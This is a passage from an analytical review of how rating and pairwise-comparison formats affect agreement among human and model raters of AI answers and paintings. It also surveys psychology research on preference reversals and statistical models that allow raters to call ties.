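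The conversion is another way to remove the effect of pooling, because it compares single choices with single pairs of scores before Elo combines anything. Agreement was still higher for comparisons, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.373 against 0.306 for ratings, and comparisons were ahead in 12 of the 15 combinations. All five experts gave the same label on 42.4% of the compared pairs, against 28.7% when the labels came from scores. This is the study's best evidence that a single comparison produces more agreement than two separate scores.

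Even here, ties may account for part of the difference. Fleiss's kappa counts a full disagreement when one expert ties a pair and another picks a winner, and experts whose scores cluster at different points on the scale will produce implied ties on different pairs. The correlations in the appendix also suggest that ties play a role. Spearman's rank correlation between two experts was 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings, but Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same or opposite order, was nearly equal at 0.552 and 0.532. A common version of tau adjusts for ties, which are frequent when 50 paintings share five scores, and this adjustment would be expected to narrow the gap.

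The other control varies the number of experts. One expert's ranking correlated with the full panel's at 0.860 on average when it came from comparisons and 0.791 when it came from ratings. With three experts, the figures were 0.947 and 0.910. This shows that the result doesn't depend on having all five experts. However, each remaining expert still contributes all her comparisons, so this control doesn't test the effect of pooling.

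The order of the two phases could also matter. The experts always compared the paintings after rating them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some familiarity may have carried over. PPaint therefore supports a modest gain from each comparison under strict counting. It is unknown how much pooling adds to the larger gap in W, because nobody gave experts equal time in both formats.

Comparisons alone also show only whether a painting is better than others, not whether it is good. Zhao and colleagues took the order of the paintings from the comparisons and fixed the 1-to-5 scale using the scores that experts agreed on most closely as reference scores. When they calculated final scores by two methods, the results differed by an average of 0.16 points with these reference scores and 0.28 without them.

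### Students judging AI answers

Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment used 720 prompts, each with two answers, from Anthropic's published preference data. Half the prompts were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 raters were computer science graduate students with an hour of training. The instructions asked about "quality" without defining it, to leave room for personal interpretations.

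Two students judged each item. Each student scored the answers from 1 to 5 and compared them at a different time and in a different order. In the comparison, they could choose A, B or neither, and they marked whether a preferred answer was a little or much better. Agreement on the winner was similar in both formats (weighted kappa was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for scores), so Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparing gives better data.

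With each format measured on its own scale, agreement was slightly higher for ratings (weighted kappa of 0.48 on scores from 1 to 5) than for comparisons (0.43 on five steps from "A much better" to "B much better"). The raw scores include any tendency of some students to score higher than others, so this can't have lowered agreement much. Ratings probably had higher agreement because single answers to many different prompts vary more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, which makes the scores easier to agree on.

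The students disagreed about largely different items in the two formats. The amount of disagreement over scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount of disagreement over comparisons. The overlap between the most contested items in each format was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the items.

That conclusion goes further than the data support, because the gap between two people's labels is a poor measure of how contested an item is. If an item's true difficulty explained only a fifth of the variation in that gap, running the *same* format twice would also produce a correlation of 0.2. The two measures also capture different things, since only the disagreement over scores includes differences in the students' levels.

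The most striking result concerns each student's consistency with herself. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by her own scores on 60% of pairs, about the same as the 59% on which two different students' comparisons matched. On these figures, changing the question alters a label about as often as changing the person does. Splitting the mismatches by type gives a different picture:

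| Labels compared | Same label | A tie against a pick | Opposite winners | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, both comparing | 59% | 22% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two students, both scoring | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.38 |
| One student, comparing and scoring | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.50 |

Students reversed their own choice between formats on 12% of pairs and contradicted another student's comparison on 19%. Most of the mismatches between formats were a tie in one format and a preference for one answer in the other. Rounding alone could produce many of these, even if a rater's judgement stayed the same.

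Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. Momentary noise could also produce the reversals, and the study can't rule this out because the students never answered the same question twice in the same format. Treating all four labels on each pair as answers to one question left agreement on the winner unchanged, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40.

### Why the results differ

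The two studies look much more alike under the same rule for ties. When one judgment is a tie and the other picks an answer, PPaint's kappas of 0.373 and 0.306 give no credit, while Dsouza and Kovatchev's weighted kappa gives partial credit.

The students chose A on 43% of pairs, B on 37% and neither on 20%, so chance agreement is about 36%. Without partial credit, their agreement on comparisons was 59%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. Their agreement from scores was 54%, which gives a kappa of about 0.28 if the scores implied A, B and a tie at similar rates.

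On this count, the students gained about 0.08 from comparing, and the painting experts gained 0.07. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore depends on whether a tie against a pick counts as a disagreement. The published agreement figures don't show whether PPaint's gain would remain with partial credit.

Pooling explains more of the contrast, because PPaint's main figure compares rankings built from hundreds of choices, while each of the students' kappas is calculated from one judgement per person per item.

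Expertise and clear criteria are plausible explanations too, but neither study varied them. PPaint's experts had a written description of every score level, which should have helped their ratings at least as much as their comparisons. Within PPaint, the vaguer dimensions seem to have gained the most from comparison. In a separate calculation in the appendix, the gap in W was 0.275 for overall quality and 0.258 for artistic conception, but 0.181 for coloration. By that pattern, the students, who had no definition of quality, should have gained more than the experts. Perhaps an undefined question hurts comparisons as well, because a rater who sees two answers together still has to decide whether to put safety or helpfulness first.

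Raters also agree more often when the paired answers are further apart in reward. Suppose every rater chooses independently according to the Bradley–Terry model. Two raters then pick the same winner on 50% of pairs when the answers have equal rewards, 61% when the rewards are one point apart, 79% at two points and 91% at three. Researchers can therefore raise agreement on comparisons by choosing pairs with an obvious winner, even if the raters are no more careful.

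An experiment on image captions shows how this can distort a comparison of formats. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight people three tasks of ten questions each. In one, people scored how well a caption described its image, from 1 to 5. In another, they saw two captioned images and chose the one whose caption fit better. In the third, they chose between two captions for the same image.

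| Task | Average gap in earlier ratings | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare captions of different images | 2.57 points | 95% | 0.85 |
| Compare captions of the same image | 1.16 points | 90% | 0.78 |
| Score captions, then turn the scores into choices | 1.39 points | 85% | 0.69 |

Minni and colleagues conclude that comparisons are more reliable, but they attribute the near-perfect agreement on different images partly to the large gaps between them. The 1.39 in the last row is the average gap over all possible pairs of the ten scored items, calculated from the ratings printed in the paper. The researchers then dropped every pair that a rater had scored equally, which probably removed many of the closest ones. The fairer test is therefore 0.78 against 0.69, which still favours comparing but rests on ten questions per task. In the different-image task, one participant's answers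 to two questions account for every disagreement.

Wide gaps in quality may also have raised agreement in PPaint. The researchers chose good, medium and poor paintings in each category, so many pairs probably had a clear winner. The students compared two model-written answers to the same prompt, which are likely to be closer in quality. Wide gaps can't by themselves explain why the experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them, because both kappas (0.373 and 0.306) cover the same 612 pairs. But they make it unwise to compare PPaint's level of agreement with that of other studies.

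### When comparing gives more accurate results

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so when a question has a correct answer, it also matters which format recovers it. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people, and each person was asked either to give numbers or to pick which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices, counting a tie as half an error.

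| Task | Error when comparing | Error when giving numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of an image to a search | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% |

The last two tasks have no right answer, so their "error" is disagreement between participants. These tasks are the most similar to preference judgements, and comparing answers reduced their error by only five and two points. Comparing helped most with judgements of physical quantities such as distance, where people may know which of two quantities is larger without knowing the size of either.

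Comparing was also faster in every task. The median time fell from 342 to 251 seconds for taglines and from 525 to 144 for spelling. The comparison version presented the items in pairs, so it was probably faster partly because there were fewer answers to give. Comparing isn't always faster, though. In PPaint, the experts' median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair and from 12 to 46 seconds per painting.

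In these results, direct choices were more accurate than choices calculated from numbers, and Shah and colleagues infer that people don't compare items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting. This counters an old argument that ratings contain everything a comparison does and more, because two scores determine an order but can't be recovered from it. The argument would work if people did compare items by subtracting scores.

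Each comparison still gives only one bit of information, so lower noise doesn't settle which format is better overall. Shah and colleagues analyse this with a simple model. A score is the item's true value plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_s$. In a comparison, the rater picks A if the true difference plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$ is above zero. With $n$ judgements spread evenly over $d$ items, the lowest average squared error per item that any method can guarantee in the worst case is

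$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_s^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,q\,\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{q^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

Here $q = \Phi(2B/\sigma_c)\,[1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_c)]$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the true values lie between $-B$ and $B$.

Both errors shrink with more judgements and grow with more items in the same way. Given enough judgements, the better format therefore depends on the noise in each judgement and on how widely the true values vary. Since $q$ is never above 1/4, the theorem guarantees that comparisons have the smaller error only when scores are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons, so it doesn't give a practical threshold.

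For two answers of nearly equal quality, the same model gives the estimated difference between them a variance of about $1.57\,\sigma_c^2/n$ from $n$ comparisons and $4\,\sigma_s^2/n$ from $n$ scores split evenly between them. Comparisons are therefore more precise if their noise ($\sigma_c$) is less than about 1.6 times the noise in scores ($\sigma_s$). But a rater has to read two answers for each comparison and only one for each score. If the total number of answers read is equal, the limit falls to about 1.13 times.

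If raters compared two answers by scoring both in their heads and subtracting, and the errors were independent, a comparison would have 1.41 times the noise of a single score. Comparing would then do better than scoring for the same number of judgements, but worse for the same amount of reading. Budgets for AI labels depend heavily on reading time because answers can be hundreds of words long.

If the true difference between two answers is twice the noise, about 98% of comparisons favour the same answer, and the variance of the estimated difference rises to $7.6\,\sigma_c^2/n$, almost five times the variance for closely matched answers. Comparisons therefore give the least information about how much better the winner is when raters agree most.

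*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends the earlier result to the Bradley–Terry model and shows that the error also depends on which pairs are compared. The total squared error grows with $d^2/n$ if raters compare all possible pairs equally often, but at least as fast as $d^3/n$ in the worst case if they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain. Scoring each item alone avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing pairs.

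To choose a format, Shah and colleagues recommend trying both on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. This works for circles and cities, but not for preferences, which have no known correct answers. They also assume that everyone judges the same true values, so their model counts lasting differences in taste as noise.

The exception that *The Benefits of Diversity* mentions is theoretical. In *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, Wang and Shah (2020) allow raters to distort their scales in any way that preserves their own order of the items. They prove that some methods using the scores beat every method that uses only the ranking those scores imply. Even badly calibrated scores are therefore worth keeping once researchers have them. But the proof doesn't show that asking for scores is better than asking for a comparison, because it compares scores with a ranking taken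 from those same scores. The experiments on Mechanical Turk compared scores with choices that people made directly.

### Model judges

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant features of an answer swayed model judges more easily when the models compared two answers than when they scored each one alone. This may be because a superficial difference is enough to decide between two answers that are otherwise close. Comparing can still help a model judge rank items. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on paintings with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads images. Its rankings had an average correlation with the experts' combined scores of 0.504 when it scored paintings directly and 0.638 when it compared every pair. However, the order of the experts' combined scores came from comparisons, which may favour a model that also compares.

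## When scores and choices from the same pool of raters conflict

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues reported that separate ratings and direct choices disagree on about 60% of pairs, both for people and for a language model. The figure is correct, but it counts a pair as a full disagreement when one method gives a tie and the other a preference. The human scores and choices also came from different people.

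The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small and now dated model, and averaged about 50 words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 1,000 of them one at a time, from 1 to 7. Other workers saw the same answers as 500 pairs and chose A, B or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the researchers pooled the labels of three of them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in each combination:

| | Choice: equal | Choice: A | Choice: B | Total |
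|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| A scored higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| B scored higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 100 |

### What the 60% counts

The two formats matched on 40.6% of pairs. On 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and on 14.2% they produced opposite winners. Ties therefore account for about three quarters of the reported disagreement. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about 66% of the time.

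Scores and choices still match poorly. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same totals would match on about 33% of pairs, so kappa is 0.11. Giving half credit when only one of the two labels is a tie raises kappa to 0.16. Chance would produce strict reversals on about 20% of pairs, not far above the 14.2% in the table. So the 60% figure overstates how often the formats contradict each other, but the scores predict the choices only slightly better than guessing would.

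Some of the ties come from the procedure. Workers were told on the comparison form to use the "equal" option sparingly, which probably made ties rarer in the choices than in the scores. Pooling scores can create ties. To check agreement between raters, Bansal and colleagues averaged three scores and rounded the result to a whole number. If they did the same here, an answer with scores of 4, 5 and 5 would tie with one that got 5, 5 and 6.

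### Nobody gave both kinds of label

An appendix to the paper lists 26 workers. Thirteen gave scores and 13 made choices, so any difference between the two groups counts as a conflict between the formats.

A rough baseline is the 62.7% agreement between one worker and the majority of three others, all of whom made choices. With a single tie given half credit, as in that baseline, the two formats agree on 63.1% of pairs. Changing both the people and the format therefore produced about as much mismatch as changing the people alone. But labels pooled from three people on each side should agree more often than one person does with a majority, so the format may still have some effect.

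Dsouza and Kovatchev's students each gave both scores and choices. By strict counting, a student's scores and choices agreed on 60% of pairs, compared with 41%, though the two figures also came from different answers and instructions.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether their result depended on which workers they pooled. They redrew three of the four workers four times, and the mismatch rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across draws. But any two draws share at least two workers per item, which reduces how much the rate can vary, and lasting differences between the two groups would also keep it steady.

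Noise could explain much of the rest. If raters picked the better answer 78% of the time in each format, and their mistakes in one format were unrelated to those in the other, the formats would agree on 66% of the pairs where both produced a winner. This matches the observed rate. Such mistakes should be more common when the answers are close, and the average gap in scores was smaller when the formats reversed the winner (1.28 points) than when they agreed (1.58). But a real change in what raters attend to would also reverse the close pairs first, so the pattern fits both explanations.

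In a check described in another appendix, raters used the same 1-to-7 scale but saw both answers together instead of separately. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters focus on different qualities when they see a pair. That may be right, but there was no second round of separate scores to show how often two rounds in the *same* format would differ.

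GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, gave both scores and choices, so differences between people can't explain its mismatches. Over 42,000 comparisons, its scores and choices matched on 42% of pairs and gave opposite preferences on 8.9%. Its prompt for comparisons didn't allow a tie, so the researchers asked twice, with the answers in both orders, and recorded "equal" if its choice flipped. This happened on 47% of pairs, so many of its "ties" reflect sensitivity to order. In a smaller test, GPT-4's mismatch rate was 50%, against 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

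Written explanations from another set of workers suggest how a real shift could happen. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on length and wording. Both answers left out the blank. The workers who scored the answers checked each against the rules, and gave one answer 4, 4 and 5 and the other 2, 1 and 2. Of the three workers who compared the answers, two preferred the one with the lower scores. One of them liked that it was more of a riddle and found the other "kind of boring". When both answers break the same rule, that rule doesn't help a rater choose between them, so the rater may decide based on something else.

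This example doesn't show which way the shift usually goes. According to the paper's abstract, raters score denser answers higher but favour accuracy when comparing, but here raters preferred the denser answer in the comparison despite scoring it lower. Length is an unlikely cause across the whole dataset, because the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

### Training on one format and testing in the other

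For the paper's second result, the researchers trained one reward model on about 24,600 scores and another on about 46,500 choices, all supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared answers directly, an answer picked at random from the 64 won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by the reward model trained on scores won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by the model trained on choices won 45.1%, a lead of 5.9 points for training on choices. When people scored the answers instead, training on scores led by 0.7 points, with a gain of 5.0 points over a random pick compared with 4.3 for training on choices.

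The deficit itself means little, because with 553 prompts the 95% confidence interval on a single win rate is about four points either way. The human judgements do support the claim that the lead from training on choices shrank or disappeared when people gave scores, so a developer who tested in only one format could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the value of the training data.

The ranking of the two systems clearly reversed when GPT-3.5-Turbo scored answers instead of comparing them. In a version with a smaller type of reward model, the system trained on choices led by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5-Turbo compared answers, and the system trained on scores led by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5-Turbo scored them. The reversal remained when the researchers turned the scores into choices and trained both reward models the same way, so the training method can't be the whole cause.

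GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have favoured somewhat different qualities in the two formats, since the winning reward model changed from one test to the other. Noisy labels don't easily explain that change. They could make one reward model worse, but it should then lose both tests. It is less certain whether people also favour different qualities in each format, because no reward model in the study was trained on human labels.

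### Reversals between choosing and pricing

Psychologists had found decades earlier that people's preferences can depend on how the question is asked, and they designed their experiments to make systematic shifts easy to tell from noise. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of gambles with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

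The students first chose which gamble in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. These are the results over six pairs:

| | Higher price for the safer gamble | Higher price for the riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier gamble | 3.1% | 45.9% |

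When students chose the safer gamble, they later put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time, but when they chose the riskier gamble, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time. They had also rated how strongly they preferred each gamble they chose. These ratings were as high when their prices later contradicted their choice as when they didn't, so the students were not indifferent between the gambles.

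Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether noise could produce this table. Suppose a student truly prefers the safer gamble with probability $p$, whichever question she answers, and that choices and prices each misreport her preference at some fixed rate, independently. Call the four cells $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, reading along the rows. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

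The right-hand side is about 0.29 here, but $p(1-p)$ can never be more than 0.25. So no true preference combined with independent errors fits the data.

The same test would not work on Bansal and colleagues' 500 pairs, because "A" and "B" are arbitrary names for the two answers. The reversals split almost evenly, at 7.8% and 6.4%, but they would also split roughly evenly if every one favoured, say, the more accurate answer. To detect a shift, someone would have to relabel each pair by a property such as accuracy or tone, just as every pair of gambles had a safer and a riskier option.

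Lichtenstein and Slovic also found that reversals persisted when they repeated the questions. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money and made each decision three times. Eleven reversed on at least some pairs in their final decisions. The transcript of Lichtenstein's interview with one student shows that he chose the safer gamble all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier one higher, at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same kind of reversal among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

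One explanation is that people set a price on a gamble by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when choosing between gambles, so their prices should systematically favour gambles with large prizes more than their choices do.

This explanation applies less well to AI answers, because a score from 1 to 7 doesn't share units with any obvious feature of an answer, the way a price does with a gamble's prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work also found that ratings of a gamble's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the odds. The experiments show that changing the response format can change a preference, but they don't give a strong reason to expect separate ratings to differ from choices.

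### Prominent qualities and qualities that are hard to judge alone

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed a theory that bears more directly on ratings. It holds that people give more weight to the most important, or prominent, attribute when they choose than when they have to work out an exact trade-off.

One problem concerned two road safety programmes. The first would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, while the second would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% picked the first. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first programme. Choosing lets people rely on a simple argument, such as saving more lives, but filling in a number forces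 them to decide how much money saving a life is worth.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option with the better prominent attribute most often when they chose, less often when they gave ratings, and least often when they matched options or put a monetary value on them. If raters consider accuracy the most important quality of an AI answer, the more accurate answer should win more often in direct choices than in scores. This systematic prediction agrees with the abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper, but not with the peeling example.

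*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) offered another explanation, based on how easily people can judge an attribute on its own. Hsee asked 202 students how much they would pay for two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion. The other held 20 discs but had more distortion, at 0.01%. Most people know whether 20 discs is a lot, but few know whether 0.01% distortion is bad.

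Some students priced both players together and others priced only one. Hsee also told half of them the range of distortion on the market, from 0.002% to 0.012%. The average prices appear in Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*:

| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Low-distortion player | 20-disc player |
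|---|---|---|---|
| Only that lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Only that lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| The range on the market | Together | $222 | $186 |
| The range on the market | Alone | $222 | $177 |

When students weren't told the range, those who saw the players together valued low distortion more, while those who saw only one valued disc capacity more. The reversal disappeared when students knew the range. All of them said how much they would pay, so the type of response can't be the cause. Hsee argued that prominence couldn't explain the reversal either, because knowing the range doesn't change how important sound quality is relative to capacity.

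Rating AI answers separately differs from choosing between them directly in both the kind of response raters give and the amount of information they see. Some research on gambles suggests that the difference in information can matter more. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people who evaluated gambles separately preferred the riskier ones whether they were choosing or setting a price.

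Evaluability also predicts that direct choices will favour accurate answers more than scores do. A rater who knows little about a subject may not notice a factual error in an answer on its own, but she might if the other answer contradicts it. She can judge politeness or layout without any comparison. This prediction overlaps with the one from prominence, but the remedy differs. If evaluability is the cause, giving raters reference material or examples of good and bad answers should bring their scores closer to their choices.

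Scores can also tie when an attribute is hard to judge. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to each rate one applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's result on an unfamiliar exam. When students knew nothing about the distribution of results, the average rating was 5.13 for an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.84 for one with 1,400. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible result and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30. Raters who don't know how good AI answers usually are may bunch their scores in the same way, so that two answers tie even though raters would clearly prefer one if they saw both side by side.

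These explanations predict different patterns in the labels:

| Explanation | Expected conflict between scores and choices | Consistent direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Equal scores where a choice names a winner | No |
| Momentary noise | Reversals, mostly between close answers | No |
| Different people in each format | Reversals where tastes differ | Only if the groups have different tastes overall |
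| Starting from a feature in the same units as the response | Prices favour gambles with large prizes | Yes |
| Prominence | Choices favour the answer that is better on the most important quality | Yes |
| Evaluability | Choices favour the answer that is better on qualities that are hard to judge alone | Yes |

### Does the question reveal a preference or help create it?

Researchers disagree about what such reversals mean. According to standard utility theory, people have underlying values, and choices, ratings and prices are different ways of reporting them. Using a reward model to give each answer one number rests on a similar assumption. Others hold that people often have no settled preference until asked, and then construct one from whatever the question makes easy to consider. Tversky took this position in a later research report, calling the effect of elicitation method perhaps the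 main observation in its favour.

A systematic reversal doesn't rule out a fixed preference, because the two formats could be biased in different ways. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ranked gambles differently when rating their attractiveness than when naming buying prices, but the pattern didn't fit Tversky and colleagues' theory of changing weights. They proposed an intermediate explanation, in which the question changes how people combine the information. On this account, someone could value a prize and a risk the same way in both formats and still rank two gambles differently.

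The CD player results give some support to the idea that people have a single preference, which formats measure badly. Students seemed to care about sound quality all along, and once they had the information to judge it, the players came out in the same order whether they were seen together or separately. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces that came with a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, and people who saw both sets preferred it. The separate judgements are hard to defend as an equally good account of what people wanted.

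Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews are harder to interpret. They questioned 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the interviewer described a series of trades, each acceptable by their own answers, that would keep losing them points. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their choices and prices both reflected how they felt. The six may have been correcting mistakes, or may have had no firm preference and given way. One student explained that his valuation of a gamble had changed because it "wasn't being compared with something".

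Two judgements can conflict without either being clearly mistaken, even when one is based on more information. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Seeing both makes the extra $100 obvious, but someone who would resent the unequal deal when seeing it alone isn't necessarily confused.

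If comparing two AI answers exposes a false claim that a rater missed when she saw one of them alone, her separate score was a mistake by her own standards. But if she finds an answer clear on its own and dull beside a livelier one, neither judgement is obviously wrong. Someone using a chat assistant normally sees only one answer, so for qualities such as tone, her score for that answer alone may better predict her satisfaction.

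## Allowing raters to call a tie

When two raters can't tell which of two answers is better, a forced choice makes them guess or fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer or the one on the left. If each picks the longer answer 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of such pairs, compared with 50% if they guess. With a tie option, both can say "about the same" and agree every time.

Even splits are common in some forced-choice data. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark of similarity judgements, several people made forced choices on the same pairs. They were unanimous on 28.8% of the pairs and split evenly on 24.3%. An even split could mean that the raters felt the options were tied or that they firmly disagreed.

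Choices between close options aren't always guesses, though. *SAM Audio* (2025), a paper on a model that isolates sounds in recordings, describes adding a tie-breaking preference question to a form on which raters scored two outputs. Raters agreed more with each other when using the combined form than when using scores alone or a preference question alone. Random guesses wouldn't have raised agreement, so the raters probably shared slight preferences that the scores were too coarse to record. They may also have shared a habit in how they broke ties. The combined form took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for the preference question alone.

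### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, every comparison has a winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two older extensions of the model that allow ties. Both give each answer a strength $\lambda = e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward.

Rao and Kupper's model from 1967 starts from the limits of perception. A rater perceives the difference in reward plus some random noise. She picks A if the perceived difference is above a threshold $\alpha$, picks B if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise calls a tie. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, this gives

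$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \nu\lambda_B} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B)(\lambda_B+\nu\lambda_A)}$$

If $\nu = 1$, the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If $\nu = 2$ and two answers each have strength 1, A wins with probability 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and so does B. The probability of a tie is (4 − 1)/(3 × 3), also one third. In general, equal answers tie with probability $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$, so a larger $\nu$ means more ties.

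Davidson's model from 1970 starts from a rule about choices instead. It requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$, as it does in Bradley–Terry, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu_D\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu_D\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu_D\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

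Setting $\nu_D = 0.5$ again gives equal answers one third each for a win, a tie and a loss. The models differ once one answer is better:

| A's lead in reward | Rao–Kupper, $\nu = 2$ (A / tie / B) | Davidson, $\nu_D = 0.5$ (A / tie / B) | Bradley–Terry (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3% | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3% | 50.0 / 50.0% |
| 1 | 57.6 / 26.9 / 15.5% | 50.6 / 30.7 / 18.6% | 73.1 / 26.9% |
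| 2 | 78.7 / 15.0 / 6.3% | 66.5 / 24.5 / 9.0% | 88.1 / 11.9% |

This difference matters when researchers drop ties and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining picks. The fitted lead is correct if raters follow Davidson's model, but it overstates the preference if they follow Rao and Kupper's. In the second case, when A's true lead is one point, A wins 79% of the remaining picks, which gives a fitted lead of 1.31 points.

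Forcing a choice has the opposite effect. If raters with the same one-point lead guess when they feel a tie, A wins 71% of the time and the fitted lead is only 0.90 points. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that this kind of bias arises even with unlimited data. It is at most 0.22 points when $\nu = 2$, but can reach almost a full point when $\nu = 5$. The proof assumes that raters guess at random. If they instead share a habit of picking the longer answer, the reward model will learn to reward length.

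### Raters with different tie thresholds

Suppose two raters have the same preference on each of 100 pairs, and these preferences range evenly from two points in A's favour to two points in B's favour. The first rater calls a tie when the preference is weaker than 0.2 points, and the second when it is weaker than 1 point.

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 25 | 20 | 0 |
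| Rater 1: tie | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Rater 1: B | 0 | 20 | 25 |

The two raters agree on 60% of pairs, and kappa is 0.45. In the table, every mismatch is a pick by the first rater and a tie by the second, so they never pick opposite winners. In a forced choice, they would have agreed on every pair with a felt difference. A researcher who sees only the 60% might miss this and conclude that they have different tastes.

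Raters differ in how often they call ties, as Zhao and colleagues found with the painting experts. For *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared the same 100 pairs of reasoning paths and called ties on 53, 41 and 48. The paper presents this task as objectively decidable, and agreement was fairly high, with kappas between 0.67 and 0.77.

Researchers could allow for such differences by giving each rater a separate $\nu$ in the Rao–Kupper model. A rater with $\nu = 1.5$ would call a tie on 20% of evenly matched pairs, and one with $\nu = 4$ would do so on 60%. Estimating these values takes many labels from each rater on pairs that other raters have also judged.

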